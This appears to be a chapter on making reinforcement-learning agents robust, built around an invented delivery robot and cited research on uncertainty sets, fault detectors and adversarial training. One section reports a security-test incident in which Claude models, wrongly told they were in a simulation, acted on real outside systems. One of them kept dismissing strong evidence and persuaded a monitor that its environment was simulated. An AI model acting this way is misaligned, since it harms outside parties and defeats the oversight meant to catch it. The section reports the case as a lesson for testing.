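The configuration c stays fixed during a trial, but it can describe the trial's whole course. For a floor that turns wet halfway through a delivery, the designers can set c to "dry for the first 20 metres, then wet". The configuration includes the friction of a tile but excludes chance events, such as whether the robot happens to slip on the tile. Kirk and colleagues similarly keep random seeds out of the context because nobody controls this kind of chance in the real world.

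The designers then choose two sets of configurations, C_train and C_test. The agent trains only on C_train, and its score is its expected return on C_test without further training. This score is an average, but designers can apply any other criterion to the same test set. The *generalisation gap* is the return on C_train minus the return on C_test. Like the performance gap between simulator and reality, it can be small for a policy that fails everywhere.

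How much the training and test sets reveal depends on how the configurations are labelled. In Procgen, a widely used collection of video games, agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full distribution of levels. A seed number generates each level, but neighbouring seeds don't produce similar levels, so the seed doesn't show whether a test level lies within the range of the training levels. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend environments that combine random generation with factors the researcher can set. Claims about a real robot need such factors so that a buyer can check whether their own floor falls within a stated range, such as friction from 0.1 to 0.9.

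Suppose training covers friction from 0.3 to 0.9 and loads from 2 to 12 kg, in every combination. A test with friction 0.5 and a load of 8 kg is *interpolation*, because both values lie within the trained ranges. Lowering the friction to 0.1 makes the test *extrapolation* in one factor, and also raising the load to 15 kg makes it extrapolation in two.

The distinction is harder to draw when the training range of one factor depends on another. Suppose the robot practised with 2 kg boxes on every floor with friction from 0.1 to 0.9, but with heavier boxes, up to 15 kg, only on the floor with the most friction. On a chart of load against friction, the training set is L-shaped. Kirk and colleagues use the term *combinatorial interpolation* for tests outside such a set but inside its *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that encloses it. Here the hull is a triangle, and an 8 kg box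 on a floor with friction 0.7 falls inside it.

The combination of the heaviest box and the slipperiest floor lies outside the triangle, so by this definition it is extrapolation, even though the robot encountered each separately in training. It is also likely to be the hardest configuration on the chart. Stating that every setting in the test also occurred in training would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that this combination did not.

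When configurations vary in many factors, most combinations can fall outside the trained limits. If training covers the middle 80% of the range of each of seven factors, it covers only 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of all combinations.

Tests inside the limits check whether the policy learned what it had the chance to learn, while tests beyond them show how much it matters if someone set the limits wrongly. A robot whose success rate drops from 99% to 97% just past the limit is a much safer purchase than one whose rate drops to 20%. Every robot trained in simulation is eventually tested beyond the limits anyway, because the real lobby differs from the simulator in ways nobody listed. Developers vary the simulator widely to try to make C_train large enough that real conditions lie close to it.

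### Uncertainty sets for variation nobody can list

Sometimes there is no factor to vary. A rubber sole deforms in a way that the simulator doesn't model, and the designers have no number for it. They may still have estimated transition probabilities P̂, from a simulator or from logged strides, and reason to think that the true ones are close. An uncertainty set makes "close" precise. The most common form is a ball around each estimate:

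D(P(· | s, a), P̂(· | s, a)) ≤ ρ

D measures the distance between two distributions, and ρ is the *radius*. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) also uses such balls for the rewards, with a separate radius. This covers some of the reward errors that Iyengar's original definition left out.

The choice of D matters as much as the radius. For example, a long stride might have an estimated probability of 0.90 of landing as planned, 0.08 of slipping a little and 0.02 of ending in a fall.

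- *Total variation*, ½ Σ |P − P̂|, is the amount of probability that has to move. A radius of 0.05 lets the chance of a fall rise from 0.02 to 0.07.
- *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Σ P ln(P/P̂), depends on how rare an outcome was. Moving 0.05 from "as planned" to "slips a little" gives a divergence of about 0.015, while moving the same amount to "falls" gives 0.039. An outcome that the estimate considers impossible is infinitely far away.
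- *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the probability moved by how far apart the outcomes are. Moving 0.05 to a landing spot 0.2 metres off gives a distance of 0.01. Moving it to the other end of the lobby, 10 metres away, gives 0.5.

If the simulator gives falls zero probability, so does every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around it, however large the radius. Such a ball is therefore a poor choice for a robot that trained only on a dry floor. The Wasserstein distance suits pushes and slips better because it accounts for how far the robot moves, and they tend to move it only a short way.

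### Choosing the radius

With logged data, the radius can follow from the number of observations, as Grand-Clément suggests. One standard formula for a single probability is Hoeffding's inequality. With n observations, the true value lies within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the observed frequency with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, 100 strides give a radius of 0.14, and 1,000 strides give 0.043. If the statement has to hold for 10,000 probabilities at once, the radius for 1,000 strides each grows to about 0.080.

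This radius covers only sampling error. Ten thousand strides on a dry floor shrink it to 0.014 and reveal nothing about ice.

Choosing a radius to cover a change in conditions takes judgement. The designers can pick the worst condition they want to cover and make the radius at least as large as its distance from the estimate. If 2% of strides end in a fall on a dry floor and 30% do on a wet one, the radius in total variation has to be at least 0.28. But a ball of that radius also contains every other way to reassign 28% of the probability, including accidents that have nothing to do with water.

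### When the set is too small or too large

A set with radius zero contains only the estimate, so robust learning becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. A set that is too small is harder to spot, but one of Grand-Clément's exercises leads to a test. Let z be the worst-case return of the best robust policy over the set. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy's true expected return is at least z. So if the data-based set contains the truth with 95% probability, the expected return is at least z with at least 95% probability. If the robot's average return over many real trials is clearly below z, the true probabilities must lie outside the set. Comparing new logs with the set can reveal this earlier, before the robot carries anything.

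Uncertainty sets that are too large include events that can't happen. Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that a gust of wind can push to a nearby position. Some common uncertainty sets let the drone jump to any position in one step. In one such set, called *R-contamination*, the next state is drawn from the training environment's transition distribution with probability 1 − R and from an arbitrary distribution with probability R.

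This has absurd consequences for the delivery robot. Suppose R is 0.1 and the worst state in the building is the bottom of a stairwell. In the worst case, every stride then has a 10% chance of putting the robot there, so it would fail to complete the 50 long strides to the desk in 99.5% of trials. It would be even less likely to complete the 80 short strides. All policies look hopeless, and long strides rank higher because they give the robot fewer chances to jump to the stairwell.

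Hwang and Hong allow the arbitrary part to lead only to neighbouring states, meaning states that some action could reach in one step in the training environment. This excludes the stairwell, but if the radius is too large and a fall is among the neighbours, the worst case still includes a fall every ten strides or so. The neighbours also come from the training environment, so if the simulated robot never fell sideways, the set leaves out sideways falls.

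A set may be too large if very different policies get nearly identical scores, or if the best policy is to stay at the door. The most direct check is to look at the transition probabilities that produce the worst case and ask an engineer whether any real floor could behave that way.

### Sets with a different radius in each direction

A single radius also ignores that some errors do much more damage than others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, study this for observation errors, where the usual set allows the same maximum error in every number the policy reads. They took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and added a constant error to one of its eleven readings at a time. The policy averaged 3,548 points without errors and 3,584 with an error of 0.4 in the torso's angle, but only 415 with the same error in the torso's speed of rotation. A shared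 radius is also arbitrary because the readings have different units, so 0.4 means radians for the angle and radians per second for the speed of rotation.

Their method therefore starts from a tolerated loss of return, β, and looks for the largest set of errors that stays within it. Each reading i gets its own limit rᵢ(s), which also depends on the state, because a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than one standing firmly. Ideally, the limits maximize the average of Σ rᵢ(s) over the states the robot visits, while the worst errors within them reduce the return by at most β. Solving this exactly is generally intractable, so the method uses an approximation. The approximation needs a constant tuned for each environment and learning algorithm, and the actual loss can exceed β. The paper describes its control over the loss as moderate.

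Such a set describes the configurations a policy can tolerate, but real configurations may fall outside it. It can't serve as the range in a robustness claim, because a fragile policy would get a smaller range and still count as robust. It is more useful as a second measurement to compare with the range. If the robot's rotation sensor can be wrong by 0.3 and the policy tolerates only 0.1, the designers know to replace that sensor.

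### When unknown probabilities are linked

Placing a separate ball around each estimate also treats errors in different places as unrelated. Grand-Clément's example with two actions shows the drawback this can have. Action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, where p can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.8. For the delivery robot, the actions could be taking the left or right corridor when a single crowd blocks one of them, so p is the chance that the left corridor is clear.

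A policy that goes left with probability x succeeds with probability xp + (1 − x)(1 − p). With x = 0.5, this is 0.5 whatever p is. Any other x has a lower worst-case success probability, which is the smaller of 0.7 − 0.4x (when p = 0.3) and 0.2 + 0.6x (when p = 0.8).

Now suppose that an imaginary opponent, whom researchers call *nature*, may pick p separately for each action. It picks 0.3 for the left corridor, which is then clear with probability 0.3, and 0.8 for the right one, which is then clear with probability 0.2. The best policy is to always go left, and the guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0.3 because nature can make the same crowd likely to block whichever corridor the agent chooses.

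A set is *sa-rectangular* if nature can choose separately for every state-action pair, as in the second version. It is *s-rectangular* if nature can choose separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, as in the first version.

The choice between an sa-rectangular and an s-rectangular set depends partly on when nature chooses the probabilities. Grand-Clément shows that if nature can change them at every step after seeing the robot's action, only the sa-rectangular version of the set matters. If nature sees the state but must commit before the action, only the s-rectangular version matters. The first case fits a crowd that closes in after watching the robot enter a corridor, and the second fits a crowd that has already settled somewhere.

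Memory doesn't improve the guarantee of 0.5. In the earlier version, where p was either 0 or 1, an adaptive policy nearly doubled its return by learning from its first attempt. Now that p can lie anywhere in the interval, it can be exactly 0.5, where both corridors are equally good and there is nothing useful to learn.

Links between *states* are a harder problem, and they are common. The friction of a polished floor is unknown, but it is roughly the same on every tile. If low friction were always worse, ignoring this link would not change the worst case, which would be a slippery floor everywhere. But high friction can trip a robot that drags its feet in a turn, while low friction makes it slide when it brakes. A rectangular set ignores the link, so its worst case can combine high friction where the robot turns with low friction where it brakes.

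In another of Grand-Clément's examples, a single p governs two states, and its worst value is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the best guaranteed return is 0.25. It would fall to 0 if p could take its worst value in each state separately. The drawback of sharing p is that the best policy then depends on where the agent starts. An agent that always starts in the second state should always take action 1 there, while one that is equally likely to start in either should do so only half the time.

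### Why general sets are hard

Rectangular sets are popular mainly because they make the worst case computable. If nature can choose separately in each state, its problem is an ordinary MDP in which the agent tries to lower the return. For convex s-rectangular sets, the robust Bellman equation yields a policy that is best from every starting state.

For general sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. The proof in Grand-Clément's notes takes the problem of deciding whether a map of n towns and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, and turns it into a robustness question.

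Let the towns be states, and let the agent earn 1 point whenever it is in the starting town. The agent has no choices to make. Nature chooses the probabilities of travelling along each road, with the restriction that the probabilities of arriving in each town also add up to 1. To keep the return low, nature wants the agent to stay away from the starting town as long as possible. Under the restriction, the average time until it returns can't exceed n steps, and nature does best if every return takes exactly n steps. This requires a round trip through all the towns. The worst-case return is therefore

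1 / (1 − γⁿ)

if such a trip exists, and higher if it doesn't. For ten towns and γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 1.54. Anyone who could always compute the worst case quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

The restriction on arrivals causes the difficulty because it links the choices in different towns. Grand-Clément also shows that the state-by-state equation gives the right answer for every reward, starting distribution and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular, at least after averages of its members are added. Some other sets remain manageable under extra assumptions.

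A finite list of configurations avoids this difficulty. Each configuration has one fixed set of transition probabilities, with the same friction on every tile. Evaluating a policy on all 65,625 therefore takes a long time but is straightforward. Factors that stay constant throughout a trial, such as friction, load and camera height, therefore belong in the list. A small ball around each listed configuration can then cover unidentified errors.

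## Recording and checking the assumptions behind the range

The delivery robot could succeed in all 65,625 configurations and still fall in use, because they are all based on the assumption that camera images arrive within the permitted sensor delay of 20 milliseconds. Walking at one metre per second, the robot moves 2 centimetres in that time. If a busy processor delays the images by half a second, the policy steers using images taken half a metre back, and the people in them have since moved.

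The designers could add delay as an eighth factor, but other things would still be the same in every configuration. These are easy to forget, because a large number of configurations looks thorough. So the designers also need a list of the things they didn't vary.

### Seven common assumptions and how they fail

Many designers assume that the policy's readings contain everything that matters. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues point out that machines usually have no reading for wear in their joints or for the health of their own sensors. In the policy's readings, these conditions look like noise, gradual change or chance. For example, a loose knee and a slippery tile can make a robot stumble in the same way, but slowing down may help only on the tile.

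Delays come from slow sensors and from safety systems that hold an action back while checking it. Adding a safety feature late in a project can therefore invalidate the assumption that actions take effect immediately.

Actuators can stick, and the usual logs may not show it. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) simulates a stuck actuator that keeps repeating an old action while the log records only the policy's commands. An engineer reading the log sees sensible commands followed by strange movements.

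The dynamics may also change over time. The rubber on the robot's feet wears smooth over months, and the feet suddenly regain their grip when someone replaces it. A configuration with a friction coefficient of 0.5 therefore describes both the floor and the condition of the feet.

A reward can be incomplete from the start because, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note, operators often take safety constraints for granted and never state them. It can also become wrong later if goals change. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list four sources of change after deployment: changing goals, the agent's own effect on its surroundings, outside changes such as seasons and ageing hardware, and situations that training never included.

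Each simulated trial starts from a reset, with the robot upright at the door, whereas a real delivery starts wherever the last one ended. A success rate of 99% per trial means an average of 99 successes before the first failure. But if that failure leaves the robot on its side by the lift and nobody picks it up, all later deliveries fail too.

Finally, regular visitors to the lobby may start to cut across the robot's path once they learn that it always gives way. Deliveries could then take longer each week even if the number of people crossing stays at four, well within the range.

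### The nine challenges of 2019

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues named nine challenges of real-world reinforcement learning in the best-known attempt to list such difficulties. They then tested eight of them in simulation and published the final version of this work in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2021.

The experiments used four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. D4PG and DMPO, two of the strongest algorithms of the time, learned each task for 30,000 trials, with five repetitions. D4PG learns a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, while DMPO's policy chooses actions with some randomness.

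| Challenge | How the researchers varied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Measured the return lost before learning settled | DMPO lost more than D4PG on every task |
| Delays | Up to 20 steps for actions and observations, 100 for rewards | Scores fell as delays grew; late rewards did the least harm |
| Many states and actions | Added up to 100 meaningless readings | Little effect on final scores |
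| Constraints the system must respect | Tightened limits, for example on joint speed | More violations, by agents that ignored the limits |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Noise, stuck or dropped sensors, altered bodies | Faulty sensors clearly lowered scores; larger changes to the body slowed learning |
| Several goals, or an unclear reward | Shifted weight from the task to the constraints | Fewer violations, then poor task performance |
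| Acting in real time | Repeated each action for up to 20 steps | Scores fell, least for the four-legged body |
| Learning from old logs | 100 to 20,000 recorded trials | D4PG failed on every task; another algorithm did reasonably well on two |
| Explainable policies | No experiment | |

The researchers also combined the challenges at three levels of difficulty. The easy level delayed actions and observations by three steps and rewards by ten. It added slight noise and ten meaningless readings, gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for one step, and varied one property of the body, such as the length of the pole. On its own, each of these conditions left the agents close to their best scores. D4PG's average scores for the combinations were as follows:

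| Level | Pole on a cart | Two-legged | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did worse than D4PG on every task at the easy level, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1.

These drops could have occurred even if the conditions didn't make each other worse. The easy level combines nine conditions, and if each took away 7% of the remaining score, 52% would be left, which is what the two-legged body kept. But the two delays do add up. If observations are three steps old and actions take effect three steps late, each movement responds to a situation six steps in the past. Testing each assumption on its own would miss this.

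The level names are also misleading in places. The humanoid's normal joint damping is 0.1, but its "easy" range is 0.6 to 0.8, at least six times as much. At the hard level, a sensor has a 10% chance per step of sticking for ten steps, so it is stuck roughly half the time, and few people would deploy a robot in that condition.

The agents in the table were trained and tested under the same difficulties, so their scores show how hard it is to learn under them. A separate experiment came closer to showing what happens when an assumption fails after training. The researchers trained D4PG under normal conditions and then changed properties such as limb length or friction, and in many cases the trained policy failed completely.

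### What has changed since 2021

Neither algorithm had a method for handling these challenges, so the scores aren't an upper bound on what newer agents can do. Walking policies trained in simulation now run on many real robots.

Benchmarks have also moved closer to real systems. The 2020 experiments added difficulties to standard simulated bodies, whereas *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) models particular systems, including a dam, a lift, a battery in a small power grid and a city's water supply. A standard learning algorithm controlled the dam better than four simple rules over 13 one-year test episodes. It also made more profit than fixed rules with the battery, but its results varied widely.

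A design that works at one scale can still perform poorly at a larger one. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Systems in Real-World Environments*, Garau Luis (2023) built a system that assigns radio frequencies to satellite beams. One design succeeded in 99.8% of cases with 100 beams but performed poorly on larger and changing problems. Other designs reached 87.3% with 2,000 beams.

The most persistent assumption has been that the world is stable. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) still names changes in the deployment environment as one of two central challenges, along with the shortage of data for learning by trial and error. According to Behdin and colleagues, most developers still train a policy, freeze it and retrain it only when performance drops. They argue that an agent should keep learning if it still receives a reward signal after deployment. One of their examples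 is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new data and update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. Online learning led to 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Continual learning suits a code editor, where a user can dismiss a bad suggestion with a keystroke, but it is harder to reconcile with a robustness claim, because test results apply only to the version tested. With updates every two hours, the agent in use after a day is twelve versions past the one that passed. The ride company Lyft, which has used continual learning to match drivers and riders since 2021, ran extensive live experiments before launching the method worldwide, and its engineers said that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

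### Five language models in a changing puzzle

Language models can change their approach during a task without retraining. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tests how well five models do this when several assumptions fail at once.

The model moves through a square grid and sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door. The map normally starts with two fragments that the model can see once it reaches them, so the third has to come from a hidden cell or from a "rule tile" whose behaviour the model must discover. When energy is high, a rule tile produces a key half the time. When energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile turns into a hazard. Looking further or uncovering hidden cells uses energy.

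Conditions also change during play:

- Up to 20% of the visible cells may appear wrongly, and up to 10% of moves fail.
- Every 25 steps, the environment can change how reliable actions are and how much energy they use.
- Every 50 steps, the player jumps to another place.
- At 100-step intervals, the player's own abilities change, so that moves fail more often or looking costs more.

Each model played 50 games on each grid size. The table shows the percentage it won.

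| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The instructions warned that the world could change and that observations could be wrong, but this general warning was evidently not enough, since no model won more than half its games on any grid.

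With 50 games, a success rate near 40% is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so most of the differences between the four stronger models could be chance. Some losses may also be due to bad luck with the rule tiles. The four stronger models took an average of 23 to 85 steps in the games they won, so many wins came before the player's abilities changed at step 100 and don't show whether the models can adapt to that change.

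Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one difficulty at a time and found that moderate noise sometimes seemed to help. But each of those results comes from only five games, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. It is also unclear whether more checking would have helped. GPT-5 mini put the most effort into gathering information early and won in the fewest steps, but on the two smaller grids it won fewer games than the other three strong models.

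### A false assumption the agent had evidence against

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models acted on real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

The wrong instruction only partly explains what happened, because the models had evidence that it was wrong. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. It sometimes noted that its next step would work whether they were real or simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of the model without the earlier history, they were much more likely to identify the system as real. In reruns with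 stronger hints, the model stopped taking harmful actions only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two other models made different mistakes. One tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised the mistake, but in most reruns from the same point it carried on. The other recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included the company.

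A robustness claim therefore can't rely only on the agent to check an assumption, even if the agent has access to the evidence. A second model that reads the agent's reasoning may not be independent enough either. One kind of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A direct check of the connection before each run would not depend on anyone's reasoning. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but that the models should have behaved well even without it. Its earlier tests had never mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality in an exercise with no permitted solution.

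### A register for the delivery robot

A register gives each assumption a test before deployment and a signal to watch afterwards. The entries below are invented, like the robot.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Test that breaks it on purpose | Signal in use | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera shows what is ahead | The lens fogs up near the door | Fog the lens halfway through a delivery | Camera and leg sensors disagree about the distance walked | Slow down, then stop |
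| Sensor delay stays under 20 ms | A busy processor queues images | Hold images back by 50, 100 and 500 ms | Time stamps on the images | Stand still until images are current |
| The feet keep their grip | The rubber wears smooth | Fit worn feet | More slips per 100 strides than last month | Take the robot out of service |
| Motors deliver at least 80% of requested torque | A motor overheats | Limit one motor to 60% | The joint lags behind its command | Lower the body to the floor and call staff |
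| A recorded delivery is a good delivery | The box arrives crushed or at the wrong desk | Send a box with a shock recorder inside | The recipient's report differs from the robot's log | Have staff confirm each delivery |
| Every delivery starts upright, at the door, with half a battery | The last delivery ended in a fall | Run 20 deliveries in a row without help | A check of position, tilt and charge | Refuse to start |
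| People don't exploit the robot's caution | Visitors learn that it gives way | Pay volunteers to delay it for a week | Trips take longer although the lobby is no busier | Deliver at quieter hours |
| The floor is level | Builders put down a ramp | Add a five-degree ramp | The tilt sensor | Turn back |

The tests in the third column show whether the designers can widen the range or must keep an assumption. If the robot still delivers with images 100 milliseconds late, the designers can add that delay to the range. If it falls, timely images remain an assumption, and the designers can check whether the time stamps triggered a stop early enough. If it falls before any signal appears, the robot needs a better sensor or a different design.

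The fallbacks depend on assumptions too. Standing still is safe on a level floor, but perhaps not on a ramp with a weak motor. A backup controller that uses the same camera as the policy also loses its view when the camera fails. Testers therefore have to try each fallback while the fault it is meant to handle is present, and in combination with other faults.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a backup controller may take over when a policy breaks a safety limit, but advise designers not to rely on it. They later explained that a policy trained without information about the limits may learn to depend on the backup. For example, if a safety system catches a walking robot every time it stumbles during training, and stumbling doesn't reduce its reward, long, risky strides remain the best choice.

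A fallback usually prevents damage without completing the task. The claim about the robot requires 99% of trials to succeed, so a stop that ends a delivery has to count as a failure, even if stopping was the right decision.

### The limits of detecting unfamiliar conditions

Most signals in the register check one known assumption. Engineers can also add a general detector, which learns what normal operation looks like and raises an alarm when something differs. The detector might catch problems nobody listed, but recent tests suggest it misses some important ones.

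*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on recordings of a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of fault. It measured the probability that a detector scores a faulty step as more unusual than a normal one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector for each fault reached 0.999 for noisy sensors and 0.998 for dropped readings, but only 0.636 for a fault that affected a single action and 0.697 for delayed observations, which look normal because they were correct a moment earlier.

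The result for delays may be too pessimistic. The delay was added to a finished recording, so the lander never acted on the delayed observations. A real delay would probably make the lander fly badly, which might be easier to notice, though perhaps not in time to help.

Alarms can come late even when the detector distinguishes faults well. For an abrupt change in the lander's dynamics, the best detector scored 0.927 but took an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise the alarm. Its threshold was its highest output on fault-free test data, which prevents most false alarms but delays detection. Another detector scored 0.899 and raised the alarm after 27 steps.

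The follow-up study by Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six tasks. The best one learns to predict how states follow from actions, compares each step with what is normal at that point in a run, and averages over the last 20 steps. Its average score was 0.958 across the four kinds of fault that the researchers could set up at comparable strengths in all six tasks. The average excludes delays because a higher delay setting didn't reliably have a larger effect in four of the tasks.

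The study also found that eight of the 15 detectors appear to find faults in recordings that have none. Their scores change during any run, so a fault that starts a third of the way through seems to cause the change. Testers can avoid this error by comparing each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run.

Detectors that measure uncertainty about future reward miss disturbances, while earlier ones that look for changed transitions miss unfamiliar states, according to *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025). *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) is much simpler, using only one average and one measure of similarity to the training data. It matched or beat heavier detectors on standard tests with about 600 times less computation. It is light enough to run on a small robot, but it might miss a short delay, which would hardly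 change an average.

For the delivery robot, false alarms could be the larger problem. When the best detector in the follow-up study was set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. If each stride counts as a step, that is about six false alarms in a 50-stride delivery. They do little harm if the robot only slows down briefly. But if each one ends the delivery, and alarms on different strides are independent, even a false alarm rate of 0.02% per stride would stop 1% of deliveries, which is the entire failure rate the claim allows.

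A time stamp, by contrast, gives the age of an image directly, so the robot doesn't need to infer a delay from strange movements. The robot can also measure its battery charge and tilt directly. General detectors are most useful for conditions it can't measure this way. If the robot responds to these detectors gently, for example by slowing down, designers can set a sensitive threshold without losing many deliveries.

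## Training an agent for the whole range

The designers of the delivery robot now have a range of 65,625 configurations and a register of assumptions. They still need one policy that works throughout the range, and training in a single configuration seldom produces one. Other training methods differ mainly in how they pick the conditions the agent learns from. Some calculate the worst case, some train an opponent to find it, some draw configurations at random, and some search for configurations where the agent does worse than it could. Designers can combine any of these methods with a memory that helps the policy identify the current configuration.

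### Planning for the worst transition probabilities

*Robust dynamic programming*, the approach that Iyengar described, works out the best return the agent can guarantee from each state. Call this V(s). The *robust Bellman equation* ties it to the values of the states that can come next:

V(s) = max_a min_{P∈𝒫(s,a)} [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. The agent picks the action that does best under the worst probabilities in its set. The equation requires the uncertainty set to be rectangular, meaning that the worst probabilities can be chosen separately for every state and action.

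Suppose the robot has to choose between two routes. The fast one pays 10 points, or −20 if the robot slips, and the slow one always pays 6. These payoffs already include whatever the robot can earn afterwards. With slip probability p, the fast route is worth

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p.

The designers know only that p lies between 0.05 and 0.30. At 0.05 the fast route is worth 8.5, and at 0.30 it is worth 1. The fast route is therefore worth at least 1 and the slow route at least 6, so the slow route is the robust choice. The routes tie at p = 0.133.

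The robust robot gives up 2.5 points a trip if the true slip probability is 0.05, but avoids losing 5 points a trip if it is 0.30. The lower limit of the interval doesn't affect the decision, so the robot would still go slowly if p could be anywhere between 0 and 0.14.

More data can reduce the performance given up for robustness. If the robot slipped on 5% of its test trips, about 270 trips would be enough for Hoeffding's inequality to put the upper limit below 0.133, and the robust choice would then be the fast route. Minimising the largest regret instead of maximising the worst-case result can also change the choice. With an upper limit of 0.20, the slow route still has the better worst case (6 against 4), but its largest regret is 2.5, compared with 2 for the fast route.

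For a task with many states, *robust value iteration* repeats this calculation everywhere:

1. Set V(s) to 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the probabilities in the uncertainty set that give the lowest value.
3. Set V(s) to the value of the best action under those probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until V hardly changes.

Each pass multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 460 passes bring it down to 1% of its initial size.

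A robot with continuous joint angles has too many states for such a list, and an infinite number of distributions to search in each. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, get round the search with a known result about Kullback-Leibler balls. If P̂ is the estimated distribution and δ the radius, the lowest expected value in the ball equals

max_{β≥0} { −β ln E_P̂[ e^(−V/β) ] − βδ }.

The formula needs only the estimated distribution and one number, β. Suppose the estimated slip probability for the fast route is 0.05 and the radius is 0.324, just large enough to include a slip probability of 0.30. The best β is then about 14.3, and the formula gives 1, the same worst case as before.

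Their algorithm learns from a fixed log of past transitions. It fits a generative model that can produce several plausible next states for each logged state-action pair, and trains a network to supply β for all the pairs at once. It then updates the value estimates with the formula above and shifts the policy towards actions with higher robust values. Training took at most 2.6 times as long as with soft actor-critic (SAC), the ordinary algorithm it builds on.

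The benefit varied a lot between tasks. When a simulated moon lander lost 20% of its engine power, the robust policy averaged 240 points and every other method fell below 180. On a running robot with altered joint damping, the robust policy stayed above 6,300 while SAC dropped below 5,950, a difference of about 6%. Cui and colleagues also report that the robust policy scored 9.8 times as high as SAC on the lander with 30% less power, but the ratio is that large mainly because SAC did so badly.

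Robust dynamic programming makes most sense when there are few states, or when the designers have logs but no simulator they can vary. It fails when the radius is wrong. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) shows this with a method that adds caution to an agent that has already been trained. Before each action, the agent plans ahead in a learned model of its environment, and the planner shifts each predicted state towards the lowest-value state within a set radius. On a simulated one-legged robot with a changed torso mass, radii from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but performance fell at 0.12. The planner also has to stop looking ahead once several copies of the learned model disagree. Without that rule, the agent in one test did worse than it did with no added caution.

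### Training against an adversary

If a simulator is available, a second learning agent can look for the worst case. *Robust adversarial reinforcement learning* (RARL), which dates from 2017, revives Morimoto and Doya's disturber in a form that suits large neural networks:

1. Give the adversary a limited way to interfere, such as a push on the robot's foot.
2. Run trials with both. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.
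3. Update the agent to do better against the present adversary.
4. Update the adversary to do more harm to the present agent.
5. Repeat from step 2.

This process may never settle. In the example of the two corridors, if the robot goes left, an adversary that can block one corridor learns to block the left one. The robot then learns to go right, the adversary follows, and so on. Each update helps the side that makes it, but neither side gets closer to the solution, which is to choose at random. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) therefore trains the agent against several adversaries at once, so that if some block the left corridor and others the right, the robot gains nothing by switching corridors.

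In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared adversarial methods with ordinary training on five simulated bodies. They varied three physical properties of each body, such as friction and torso mass. They trained all agents with versions of the TD3 learning algorithm for five million steps, with ten repetitions. Scores in the table are scaled so that ordinary TD3 trained in one configuration scores 0 and M2TD3, whose adversary sets the physical properties directly, scores 1.

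| Training | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| One configuration (TD3) | 0 | 0 |
| Random configurations | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Adversary sets physical properties (M2TD3) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Adversary alters the agent's actions (NR-MDP) | −0.58 | −0.58 |

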